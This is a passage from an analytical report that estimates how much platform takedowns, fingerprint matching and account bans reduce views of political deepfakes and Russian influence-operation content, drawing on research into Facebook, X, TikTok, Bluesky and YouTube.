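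The simple formula underestimates how much engagement late removals can prevent. If engagement halved every three hours, almost none would be left after two days, but posts in the 2023 data got 16.5% of their engagement after the first 48 hours. Removing a post that is already a week old still can't prevent much.

The studies have errors in both directions. Goldstein and colleagues checked each post once a day, so a deleted post may have survived up to 24 hours longer than they recorded, in which case its removal prevented less than they estimated. But their data miss many posts that Facebook deleted within hours and all those it blocked before publication, so they leave out its fastest interventions. The researchers also couldn't see why a post disappeared. Some owners must have deleted their own posts, although the pattern of deletions suggests that Facebook removed most of the posts that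 disappeared.

Both studies leave out displacement. If some of the prevented audience found a copy, the net reduction was smaller than 21% or 30%.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to AI-made political fakes. Most of the deletions in the 2023 data were spam, which a platform can identify without checking whether a politician really said something. A political fake may take longer to judge, or platforms may review it sooner because an election is near. The pages in both studies also had followers who saw their posts at once. A fake from an unknown account has to spread through shares and recommendations, so its views may come later, and a takedown after a day might prevent more than a quarter of them.

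### Delays on five platforms

For platforms other than Facebook, the best evidence on delays comes from a public EU database. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to file a statement there when they moderate content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025, revised February 2026), Truong, Kim and colleagues used the 2024 statements in which the platform gave illegality as the reason. They counted the days between the posting date and the moderation date, then fitted the curve from the random-delay formula, e^(−t/τ), to find each platform's mean delay.

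| Platform | Statements | Fitted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The researchers call these estimates optimistic because the curve fits short delays well but underweights posts that stayed up for many months. They left out X because its filings looked suspicious.

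However, the table probably overstates how long platforms take to remove political deepfakes. About 92% of the YouTube statements concern copyright, and removing an old film clip is rarely urgent. Defamation is a closer match for a fake about a politician, and its fitted delay was 36 days on YouTube and 5 days on TikTok. Even that comparison is loose, because platforms attribute more than 99% of their moderation decisions to their own terms rather than the law, and the researchers excluded all of those. The table would omit a political deepfake that a platform deleted for breaking its rules on impersonation.

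Truong and colleagues then simulated how such delays affect the audience for illegal messages. They used real Twitter data to build a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links. Simulated users post messages and reshare what they find in their feeds, favoring messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of messages are illegal. At each step, every illegal message has a fixed chance of removal, which the researchers set to match a given mean delay. They ran the model 70 times with removal and 70 times without for each of a range of delays from two hours to 739 days.

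With mean delays under nine hours, removal cut the prevalence, reach and impressions of illegal content by 95% to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, it cut reach and impressions by only about 60%. The effect on prevalence persisted at longer delays, but it too had disappeared at 46 days. The delays at TikTok and Facebook fall within the range where removal still reduced prevalence, while those at Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are too long.

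The simulation favors takedowns by assuming that a removed message disappears from every feed at once and that nobody uploads it again. It also assumes that illegal messages are as appealing as any others and that users see only what the accounts they follow have shared. The last assumption fits the Twitter of a few years ago better than TikTok, where most people watch what the recommendation system picks.

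The nine-hour threshold also needs some caution because the model seems to have no time unit shorter than a day. The researchers used daily activity to calibrate how often users post, and the formula that converts delays into removal chances treats one step as one day. A mean delay of nine hours therefore becomes a 93% chance of removal at each daily step, but a real tweet gets half its views within 80 minutes. The simulation is better evidence that takedowns delayed by weeks are useless than that takedowns with a nine-hour delay are nearly perfect.

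### Twenty-four hours in a branching model

Schneider and Rizoiu were more hopeful, at least in their summary. They found that removing harmful posts 24 hours after they appear can still help, even on Twitter.

The researchers treat an online discussion as a branching process, as epidemiologists treat an infection. Each post leads on average to n further posts, and each of those leads to n more. If n is below 1, the chain dies out, and one post produces an average of 1 / (1 − n) posts in all, counting itself. Deleting a post after 24 hours prevents the posts it would have directly led to after that, which lowers n. They assume that every harmful post that follows is also deleted 24 hours after it appears.

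They fitted this model to tweets from the second half of 2022, 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the typical n, the average number of further posts that each post directly led to, was 0.75, so one post led to a total of four, including itself. The fitted curve implies that about 14% of these direct successors arrive after the first day. Without them, n falls to about 0.65 and the total to about 2.8, a reduction of 29%. For the nationalist hashtags, n was only 0.44, and the same calculation gives a 13% reduction. Removal helps more with contagious content because each post it prevents would have led to more posts.

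The 14% is surprising because the typical half-life for #climatescam was only 7.5 minutes. If the rate of new posts had kept halving that quickly, almost none would have been left to prevent after a day. Schneider and Rizoiu instead used a power law, under which the rate drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly, leaving a long tail of later posts. Some tail is certainly real, but theirs looks too long. Under their model, a tweet would take about 55 days to collect 95% of its direct successors. Facebook items took about three days to reach 95% of their views, and the decline in those views over several days did not fit a power law. Views on Facebook are not directly comparable to successors on Twitter, but if Twitter's tail is shorter than the model assumes, a 24-hour removal prevents less than the estimated 13% to 29%.

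At 24 hours, the simulation by Truong and colleagues gives a larger cut (about 60%) than Schneider and Rizoiu's branching model (29% or 13%), contrary to what the papers' conclusions suggest. Part of the reason is that 24 hours is an average in the simulation, and nearly two-thirds of the posts come down sooner, whereas none do in the branching model. The simulation also deletes a message from all feeds at once, which stops everything that descends from it, while the branching model gives each descendant its own day online. The branching model also counts further posts, not views.

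Truong and colleagues are pessimistic because the delays they found in the database run from days to months. Schneider and Rizoiu tested a 24-hour limit but did not examine how long platforms actually take. They describe that limit as the EU requirement, although the Digital Services Act only tells platforms to act "expeditiously". Removal within a day would probably help a good deal, but the database suggests that platforms usually take longer to remove illegal content.

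### Time before anyone reports a post

Legal deadlines, like India's, generally run from a notice or an order, so they cover only the second part of the delay:

- Takedown delay = time before notice + time from notice to removal

India cut its removal deadline from 36 hours to three, but the effect depends on how soon officials order the removal. Suppose again that the rate of views halves every six hours, and that the platform uses all the time it has. If officials order a removal one hour after publication, the shorter deadline raises the share of views prevented from 1% to 63%. If they order it a full day after publication, the share rises from 0.1% to 4%.

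According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms already report median response times below 24 hours after a notice. Platforms' reports for Germany and Austria in 2022 show that they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. The fitted delays, measured from publication, are much longer, at 6 to 286 days, which suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone flags a post. The researchers couldn't check this directly because the database doesn't record when a platform first learned of a post.

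Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, because shorter deadlines leave less time to check a post. The Talarico video was not an obvious case, since checking it took a telephone call. A video in which a candidate announces she has left the race is much easier to check.

### The Catherine Connolly deepfake

On the evening of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI-generated Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, announced that she was withdrawing from the race. An AI-generated political correspondent then said that the vote would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president.

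The Irish Times reported that the video was online for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed it. Engadget's *Meta removes AI deepfake video of Irish presidential candidate* mistakenly cited the newspaper for nearly 30,000 shares, and the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, repeated the error. The mistake makes it seem that nearly every viewer shared the clip, when fewer than one in a hundred did.

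Some reports gave higher view counts. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gave more than 160,000 Facebook views for the video, and The Irish Post's *Catherine Connolly targeted with fake AI video announcing end to campaign* gave nearly 200,000 for "these videos". The most likely explanation is that the 160,000 views were for a series of videos over several days, as the site Briefly says in its summary of Irish Independent reporting. The Irish Post also mentions earlier fakes from the same account, which claimed that over half of the ballots had been spoilt and stayed up for days. If both reports are right, the earlier fakes had about four times as many views as the one that made the news.

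The number of views the removal prevented depends on a half-life that nobody outside Meta knows. The estimates in the table work backwards from 30,000 views in 12 hours, using the fixed-delay formula.

| Assumed half-life | Views if the video had stayed up | Prevented by removal at 12 hours | Views if removed after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 32,000 | 2,000 (6%) | 16,000 |
| 6 hours | 40,000 | 10,000 (25%) | 11,700 |
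| 24 hours | 102,400 | 72,400 (71%) | 8,500 |

The 30,000 views are consistent with a removal that prevented almost none of the potential views and with one that prevented most of them. The longer half-lives are probably more realistic, because the video spread overnight, when few people in Ireland were looking at Facebook. Twelve hours from a Tuesday evening ends on Wednesday morning, so the removal would have come just as a second wave of viewers was waking up. A formula with a smoothly falling rate does not capture that wave. In every row, removal after three hours would have cut the actual audience by nearly half or more.

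Removing the video within three hours seems to have been possible. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. He was happy with the speed of the response. Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that the commission said it learned of the video on Tuesday evening and immediately asked the platforms for an urgent review. If that is right, most of the 12 hours came after Meta had notice, the opposite of the pattern that Truong and colleagues infer for illegal content. Nobody has published the time of the message or of the removal, and the Irish Times says that Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent got in touch. A legal deadline of 24 hours from notice would have made no difference, because Meta acted well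 within that time.

After Meta removed the video, people could still watch it on X, where it had also drawn tens of thousands of views. Soon after receiving a report, YouTube terminated the account that had posted the video there.

*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) gives a wider set of response times from the same election. O'Brien and Culloty work for the Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that monitors disinformation. The branch flagged 177 posts and accounts to platforms through a special election channel. TikTok took six hours on average to respond, Meta eight and LinkedIn about 20, though many items stayed up for days. With a six-hour half-life, and if posts had been flagged as soon as they were published, removal after those delays would prevent 50%, 40% and 10% of views, respectively.

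But the platforms often responded by deciding to do nothing. They acted on 87 of the 177 items, and 49 of those were illegal election-day posts, mainly photographs of ballots, which are easy to recognise. They acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated election items. TikTok acted on five of its ten and YouTube on eight of its nine, while Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn did nothing about the seven they received. Seven of YouTube's eight actions were labels, so those videos kept getting views.

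## Copies that survive on the same platform

By the time a platform deletes a fake, other users may have posted the same file, as they did with the Talarico video on X. Platforms find such copies mainly by hash matching, in which software reduces each upload to a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files already banned.

### How fingerprints match

Software calculates an exact hash from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. But changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and so does compressing the video again, which many apps do automatically. Exact hashes therefore miss many copies that look the same to a viewer.

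A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One basic method divides a frame into a coarse grid and writes 1 for each square brighter than the frame's average and 0 for each darker one. For example, a four-by-four grid gives 16 bits per frame. A small edit changes only a few bits. To compare two files, the software counts the bits that differ and treats the files as copies if the count is at or below a chosen threshold.

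| File | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the banned fake |
|---|---|---|
| Banned fake | 1100 1110 0111 0001 | 0 |
| Copy with a small logo added | 1100 1100 0111 0011 | 2 |
| Genuine interview in a similar studio | 1010 1100 0111 1001 | 4 |
| Copy with the picture cropped | 0110 0111 0011 1000 | 7 |

No threshold lets the platform remove both copies and keep the genuine interview. With a threshold of 2, it catches the copy with the logo but misses the cropped one, and with a threshold of 7, it catches both copies but also deletes the interview.

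Longer fingerprints make accidental matches much rarer. A random 16-bit string has a 40% chance of differing from the banned one by 7 bits or fewer. PDQ, an image hash that Facebook released in 2019, has 256 bits, and its developers suggested counting two images as a match if they differ by about 31 bits or fewer. Unrelated pictures differ by about 128 bits on average, so they almost never match by chance. The remaining false matches mostly involve pictures that are alike, which are common in political footage. A deepfake that changes only a candidate's mouth and voice in a real interview will have nearly the same picture fingerprint as the real interview.

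Matching the soundtrack as well as the picture helps separate the two. It also helps find copies whose picture someone has altered too much to match, whether on purpose or by filming a screen.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the first attack live on Facebook. The company said that the video had about 4,000 views before it deleted the original. In the first 24 hours it removed 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them (about 80%) at upload, before anyone could watch them. Up to 300,000 others got onto the site, and the company did not say how many views they drew. If 300,000 copies averaged ten views each, they would have drawn 3 million views, 750 times as many as the original.

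Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Screen recordings were particularly hard to match, so the company turned to audio matching to find more of them.

Much of this copying would probably have happened even if the original had stayed up, since many of the people who uploaded the video presumably wanted others to see it. According to Facebook, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone alerted the company to the video.

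Matching has improved since. Facebook published the code for its image and video matching tools later in 2019, and newer systems use neural networks that can recognise a picture after heavier editing, though they still need a threshold for what counts as a match. Large platforms also share fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, but its database is for terrorist and violent extremist material, not election fakes.

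The Christchurch video was in some ways easier to moderate than a political fake. Every copy came from one recording, and Facebook chose to remove even edited versions that showed no violence, so its reviewers didn't have to decide which uses were acceptable. A platform can't sensibly remove every version of a political fake, because some appear in news reports and fact-checks.

### Replacing a banned clip with a new one

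Before generative AI, someone whose fake video was taken down had to alter the file or put work into making another. Now they can give a video model the same script and get a clip with a different face, voice and background. The new clip shares no frames with the deleted one, so it doesn't match the deleted clip's fingerprint.

Matryoshka, the Russian network behind the fake celebrity clips, already spreads the same message through many different videos. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with the CNN logo in which fake celebrities called Democrats criminals and urged people not to vote for them. A fingerprint of one clip would help X find re-uploads of that clip, but not the other 15.

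Suppose that matching blocks a share c of re-uploads, and that a share r of the new posts are freshly generated clips, which it can't block. Then:

- Share of new posts that get through = 1 − c × (1 − r)

If a platform blocks 80% of copies at upload, as Facebook did after Christchurch, and nobody generates new clips, 20% of posts get through. If half of the posts are new clips that the platform doesn't catch, 60% get through.

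The new clip, however, has none of the old post's shares or replies, and links to the deleted post don't lead to it. Its audience depends on the accounts that push it. The clip's views may not have been displaced from the old post, either. Matryoshka seems to produce its variants in batches, so most of them would probably have appeared without the takedown.

### Matching claims, voices and faces

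Regenerated clips still share a message. Software can transcribe the speech in a video, read the text on screen, and compare both with claims that reviewers have already rejected. This claim matching would probably group the 16 celebrity clips together. It would also pick up news reports about them and Democrats' replies, so a platform could use it to give reviewers a list, but not to delete posts automatically.

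YouTube's likeness detection searches uploads for a participant's face and lets the participant request the removal of videos it finds. The company opened it to creators in its partner programme in October 2025 and to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026. Participants prove who they are with an identity document and a video of their face.

YouTube has published little about the tool's accuracy, and it warned early users that the results might include real footage of them. For a politician, most of the results would be real footage. If 2,000 uploads a month show a candidate and 20 are deepfakes, a perfect face matcher returns all 2,000, and someone still has to pick out the 20 because the matcher doesn't detect whether AI made a video. Voice matching has the same weakness, since it would also match a candidate's real speeches.

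Face matching also misses fakes that don't show the politician. The Talarico video showed a supposed former pupil, who had no reason to register his face with any platform. Many Matryoshka videos show nobody in particular. Nazari and Smirnova's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* describes the typical clip as stock footage with a news outlet's logo, on-screen text and ominous music.

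### Accounts made to be thrown away

Some networks use accounts they expect to lose. Nazari and Smirnova, who work for two organisations that monitor influence operations, found that Matryoshka uses two sets of accounts on X. A seed account publishes the video, and other accounts like and repost it. Typically an account posts or amplifies one item and then goes silent. Suspending such an account does no more than deleting that one post, because the account would not have posted again.

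Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, uses similar methods to promote links to cloned news sites. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a campaign from 7 to 9 October 2026 aimed at the US midterms and elections in Israel and France. More than 50 seed accounts each posted once on X, and more than 1,000 others quoted those posts in popular conversations, about 80 times a minute. About 38,000 of an estimated 150,000 quote-posts were still visible on 10 October, after X had suspended many of the accounts.

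Operators often have replacement accounts ready before a suspension, so how soon replacements appear afterward is partly the wrong thing to measure. Doppelgänger's seed accounts were a month old when they first posted, and most of the others were two days old. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the account that posted the Talarico video was similarly set up in September and then left idle for a month. Shalev's source is unclear and his newsletter is openly partisan, so this is weaker evidence than Alethea's.

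Replacements also appear quickly when operators do react to a ban. *End of election campaign on TikTok*, by the Moldovan journalism centre CJI, reports that several pages TikTok blocked before the country's 2025 parliamentary election were soon back. Material from one reappeared on a channel created two days before the vote, whose name ended in 4.

Several research groups have measured how much content from these networks the platforms remove. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* and DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) cover Doppelgänger on X. Alliance4Europe's *Sky's the Limit* covers its early activity on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers Matryoshka, which many researchers call Operation Overload.

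| Network and platform | What researchers counted | Share removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger on X, June 2024 | 1,366 accounts | About half by 4 September 2024 | Science Feedback |
| Doppelgänger on X, early 2025 | Sampled accounts | 95% of those posting sets of four images, 73% of those posting one video or image | DFRLab |
| Matryoshka on X, January to March 2025 | Sampled posts | 20% | ISD |
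| Matryoshka on X, April to June 2025 | Sampled posts | 73% | ISD |
| Matryoshka on TikTok and Bluesky, April to June 2025 | Sampled posts | More than 90% | ISD |
| Doppelgänger on Bluesky | A small set of accounts | About 70% within three days | Alliance4Europe |
| Doppelgänger on X, October 2026 | About 150,000 quote-posts | About 75% within three days | Alethea |

X clearly removes more than it did in 2024. When 11 organisations published a report on Doppelgänger in September of that year, 663 of the posts they had identified were still online, and 656 of those were still up three weeks later. The shares in the table are rough, though. Researchers find these accounts by looking for known patterns, which a platform's filters probably catch too, and that would make the shares too high. But the samples leave out accounts that a platform deleted before the researchers looked, which would make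 the shares too low.

TikTok's removal rate of more than 90% against Matryoshka may mostly reflect how well known that network is, and may not extend to less familiar ones. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, bought fake engagement on several platforms and then reported the accounts that supplied it. According to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, Facebook had removed 25% of the reported accounts after five weeks, Bluesky 23%, YouTube about 8% and TikTok about 7%. TikTok cleaned up the posts that the researchers raised with it directly, but similar activity continued elsewhere on the platform.

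### Removal rates and real audiences

Removal rates also don't account for timing. On 18 August 2026, less than a month before Sweden's election, Matryoshka posted at least six fake news videos on X. Sweden's public broadcaster exposed them the next day. On 22 August Nazari and Smirnova reported them to X as illegal impersonation. X replied on 23 August that the videos were not subject to removal on the legal grounds of scams and fraud in Sweden, but deleted them on 24 August. By then the network had moved on to the French presidential race, yet a table of removal rates would count the deletions as a complete success.

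The posts had between 133,000 and 211,000 views each, but bots probably accounted for a large share. ISD likewise found no notable engagement from real users on the Matryoshka posts that platforms had left up in 2025. Faster removal would therefore probably have prevented few real views. The main reason to delete the posts early is that a popular account might share one. Nazari and Smirnova say this has happened to earlier Matryoshka videos, which then spread much further.

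Bluesky seems to act faster than X, and Matryoshka has responded by changing the kind of account it uses. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) found that in early 2025 Matryoshka was impersonating political candidates and university staff who had not yet joined Bluesky. By spring 2026 it was hijacking real accounts, including those of journalists and academics. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Bluesky removed as many as a couple of thousand posts, which appeared in waves from April. Bluesky also suspended some accounts until their owners reset them, so those suspensions affected real people.

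Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) reports Bluesky's own figure of an average of 50 views per post before removal. At that rate, two thousand posts would have had about 100,000 views in total, fewer than the counter showed for a single Swedish video on X. Quick removal may not fully explain the low view count, since most of the hijacked accounts were old and dormant and may have had few active followers.

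By late May 2026, Bluesky had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed operations that year. heise online's *Bluesky* reports almost 3,600 suspensions for influence operations in all of 2025. Bluesky is removing more accounts, but the operators have not run out of them.

Storm-1516, the network that researchers blame for the Talarico video, is a different problem because its stories reach real people. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, studied 77 of its operations. Disposable or paid accounts first publish a fake, foreign media sometimes repeat it, and a network of pro-Russian accounts then spreads it. Only the first stage depends on disposable accounts.

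Accounts that spread this material can last for a long time. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) found that X accounts already linked to the network started or helped spread four false stories that summer. In a separate case, Voltsichina and van der Noordaa's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* traced more than 550 fake accounts that had boosted political posts around the Dutch election of October 2025. Some of them also boosted posts about Hungary's April 2026 election.

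Platforms would probably reduce Storm-1516's reach more by removing its regular amplifiers than by removing the accounts that post first, because suspending an account that is used for years prevents future views, while suspending a throwaway account does not. Platforms also leave up some of its most successful posts. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that a fabricated story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, had at least 2.3 million views on X and was still online without a warning label.

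### Copies in news reports, fact-checks and jokes

A fingerprint match shows that an upload contains the banned footage, but not why someone posted it. Lead Stories illustrated its article on the Talarico fake with a still from the video, and a television report or a comedian might use several seconds of it. The most useful distinction when counting surviving copies is whether viewers can tell from the post that the clip is fake.

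Re-uploads that present the clip as real should count fully toward its total views, as should regenerated versions. News reports and fact-checks need a separate total because they expose more people to the claim but also correct it. Jokes belong in that separate total if they make it obvious that the clip is fake, unless people repost the clip without the joke.

In the earlier example, a clip would have reached 1,000,000 views, but the platform removes it at 400,000 and it then gets 150,000 displaced views. If 100,000 of those come from news reports that include a correction and 50,000 from hostile copies that don't, the total audience falls by 45%, but the audience that sees the clip without a correction falls by 55%.

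Views that come with a correction still matter, particularly for Matryoshka, which seeks out fact-checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, recorded more than 700 emails that the operation had sent to its targets since September 2024 and nearly 600 separate pieces of fake content. ISD advises journalists to cover the network only when a fake has drawn real engagement, the network's tactics have changed, or a large body of data would help people recognise it.

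A platform that automatically deletes every match will remove some fact-checks along with the hostile copies. It can avoid this by sending doubtful matches to a reviewer, but the hostile copies among them stay up until someone reviews them.

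## What banning accounts does to their audience

Banning an account can prevent far more views than deleting one of its posts, because it also stops future posts. Suppose an account posts one political fake a week for the ten weeks before an election, and each would get 200,000 views. If views halve every six hours and the platform deletes each post after 12 hours, it prevents a quarter of the views, or 500,000. If it instead bans the account when it deletes the first post, it prevents 1.85 million, minus any views that go to copies or new accounts. The owner also loses the account's followers and has to start again with none. But the ban also blocks any lawful posts the account would have made.

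Bans are most practical when a few accounts do most of the sharing. In 2016, 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of the fake news on the platform, according to earlier research cited by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*. The sharing of AI-generated images is less concentrated. Chen and colleagues collected 24.7 million tweets about the US presidential election from July to September 2024 and used GPT-4o to identify the AI-generated images. Of the accounts that posted any image, 10%, or about 38,000, posted 80% of the AI-generated ones. Those accounts were 1.2% of the 3.1 million in the data, 12 times the share for fake news. Twitter has banned more than 38,000 accounts in a week, but many of these images probably broke no rule.

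How early an account shares a false story also matters. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, a modelling study, describes accounts with hundreds of thousands or millions of followers that spread several false stories around the 2020 US election. A large account that regularly shares such stories within the first five minutes spreads them far more than a small one that shares them hours later. However, a story may keep spreading without the large accounts if enough small ones share it.

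### Twitter after 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. In the following days Twitter banned Trump and about 70,000 other accounts that it blamed for spreading misinformation, including many that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened next by counting tweets and retweets that linked to websites known for misinformation. It used a panel of more than 500,000 American users matched to voter records, which keeps out most bots and foreign accounts.

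Twitter banned 1,361 members of the panel between 8 and 12 January, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Those members had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, so removing them would have cut the total by about a quarter even if no one else had changed their behaviour.

Among panel members who kept their accounts, the 26.4% who had followed at least one banned account also retweeted less misinformation after the ban. Some of that fall is automatic, because nobody can retweet an account that no longer exists. Some of the heaviest sharers also chose to leave Twitter. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a press release from the University of California, Riverside, reports that the panel had included about 600 "super sharers", the top 0.1% for misinformation, and that more than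 half of them were gone after the ban. It also reports that the number of members who shared QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

Because Twitter acted so suddenly, McCabe and colleagues could treat the ban as a natural experiment and look for a break in the daily figures. They found an average fall of 103 misinformation tweets a day. But the riot had happened only two days before the bans began, and Congress had confirmed Joe Biden's victory in between, which weakened the main false story of the previous two months. Some people may also have tweeted less out of shock. The researchers therefore say they can't identify how much of the fall the ban caused.

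Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that misinformation dropped as soon as Trump won in 2016, but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January. The drop in January 2021 was therefore probably not the usual decline after an election, though it could still be an effect of the riot. The figures cover only Twitter, and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that more sharing on other platforms may have made up for the drop.

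A count of posts that link to misinformation sites also wouldn't include political deepfakes uploaded directly to X. The findings on followers probably apply best to fakes that spread through retweets of well-known accounts.

### Influencers before and after a ban

A study of many bans on different dates is much less exposed to the events of one week. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, examined 165 bans of 101 people by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. The researchers found the bans by searching the titles of Reddit posts and confirmed each one with a reliable source. They measured attention by Google searches for each person and views of the person's Wikipedia article. These count interest from anywhere on the internet, so they should reflect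 it if an influencer becomes just as popular on another platform. They are less likely to capture loyal fans who already know where to find the new account.

An influencer's popularity can fade without a ban, so comparing attention before and after one isn't enough. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in attention for a banned person with the change over the same period for someone similar whom the platforms haven't banned yet.

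Suppose searches for one influencer fall from 1,000 a day before a ban to 300 a day a year later. Over the same year, searches for a second influencer, whom the platforms will ban only later, fall 20%, from 500 to 400. Without the ban, searches for the first influencer would presumably also have fallen 20%, to 800. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore the drop from 800 to 300, or about 63%, rather than the full 70%. One real pair the researchers compared was Jayda Fransen, a British far-right politician, and Tom Fitton, an American conservative activist who was banned many months later.

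The method assumes that, without the ban, attention to the banned people and to the comparison group would have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can check this for the period after the ban, but the researchers found that in the year before it, attention to the two groups moved in parallel until the last month, when interest in the people about to be banned jumped.

Attention was also high in the month of the ban, then fell steadily. After 12 months, it was 63% lower on Google than it would have been without the ban (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%).

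If a platform bans somebody two weeks before a vote, polling day falls during the early jump in attention, months before the large reductions. The scandal that led to the ban must explain some of the jump, so the jump doesn't show that the ban itself made anyone more popular.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true reduction is at least as large as their estimate, because the same scandal would normally bring attention and so could only hide part of the ban's effect. This is convincing for the first few months but less so for a whole year. People can also lose a broadcasting job or a book deal over a scandal, and the method would count the resulting loss of attention as an effect of the ban.

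Bans reduced attention more for the third of influencers who had been most popular a year earlier. The effect was also larger for people banned for misinformation or manipulation, though they accounted for only 23 of the 165 bans. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add in the version published in 2025 that bans on several platforms cut attention further.

Temporary bans, which made up a third of the total, also reduced attention. The researchers found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. But their data are too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. On Google, attention after a temporary ban could plausibly be anywhere from 46% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one.

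The researchers suspect that bans mostly remove casual attention from people who come across an influencer in a feed. Devoted fans will search for the new account. If that is right, it is encouraging for efforts to limit political fakes, because the voters a campaign worries about are mostly people who see a clip by accident.

### Facebook's removal of hate-group leaders

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, found a similar difference between casual and committed audiences. Both worked at Meta, so they could see what individual Facebook users had viewed. They studied six operations in which the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Their sample was 26,359 people who had interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts in the month before.

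The operations happened on different dates, depending on when investigators had collected enough evidence and not on anything the members or their audiences did. Thomas and Wahedi could therefore compare users whose organisation had just lost its leaders with users whose organisation still had them. This is another difference-in-differences design, and it isolates the effect of the removals much better than the Twitter data can.

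Members of these audiences had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. The removals cut that by nearly half a post, or about 10%. Members also saw fewer hateful posts from other people, so on average they did not replace the removed posts with others. The effect was strongest among those who had seen the least from the removed members. The quarter who had seen the most viewed and posted more hateful content at first, but within two months they were viewing and posting less than expected.

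The 10% fall can't be compared directly with the 63% fall for influencers, because it covers hateful posts from every source, while the influencer study measured only attention to the banned person.

Meta benefits from finding that its removals work, and outsiders can't check the analysis because the company doesn't share the individual data. Meta also used its own classifier to identify hateful posts. Thomas and Wahedi could not see what the same people did on other platforms. They expect their findings to apply best to networks where users interact and form communities, and less well to services that rely on individual recommendations. The study is therefore a better guide to what would happen if X removed the long-lived accounts that amplify Storm-1516's stories than to how a ban affects a clip that TikTok recommends to strangers.

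### Vaccine posts on Facebook and Twitter

Researchers have not agreed on whether bans work, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*. Two studies of posts about vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic are the main evidence that people can find the same kind of content again without leaving the platform.

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tracked 206 anti-vaccine Facebook pages and groups. In December 2020 the company announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that kept posting them. By the end of February 2022, 65 of the 206 were gone. The researchers used data from the year before the policy to forecast what would have happened without it, then compared the forecast with what happened.

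| Anti-vaccine venues | Posts, compared with forecast | Engagement, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | −51% | −27% (interval −72% to +90%) |
| Groups | −68% | +33% (interval +5% to +69%) |

The groups had about a third of the expected posts but a third more engagement than expected, so the average remaining post got roughly four times the expected engagement. If engagement tracks views and the removals caused the change, then D, the ratio of displaced to prevented views, was above 1 in the groups.

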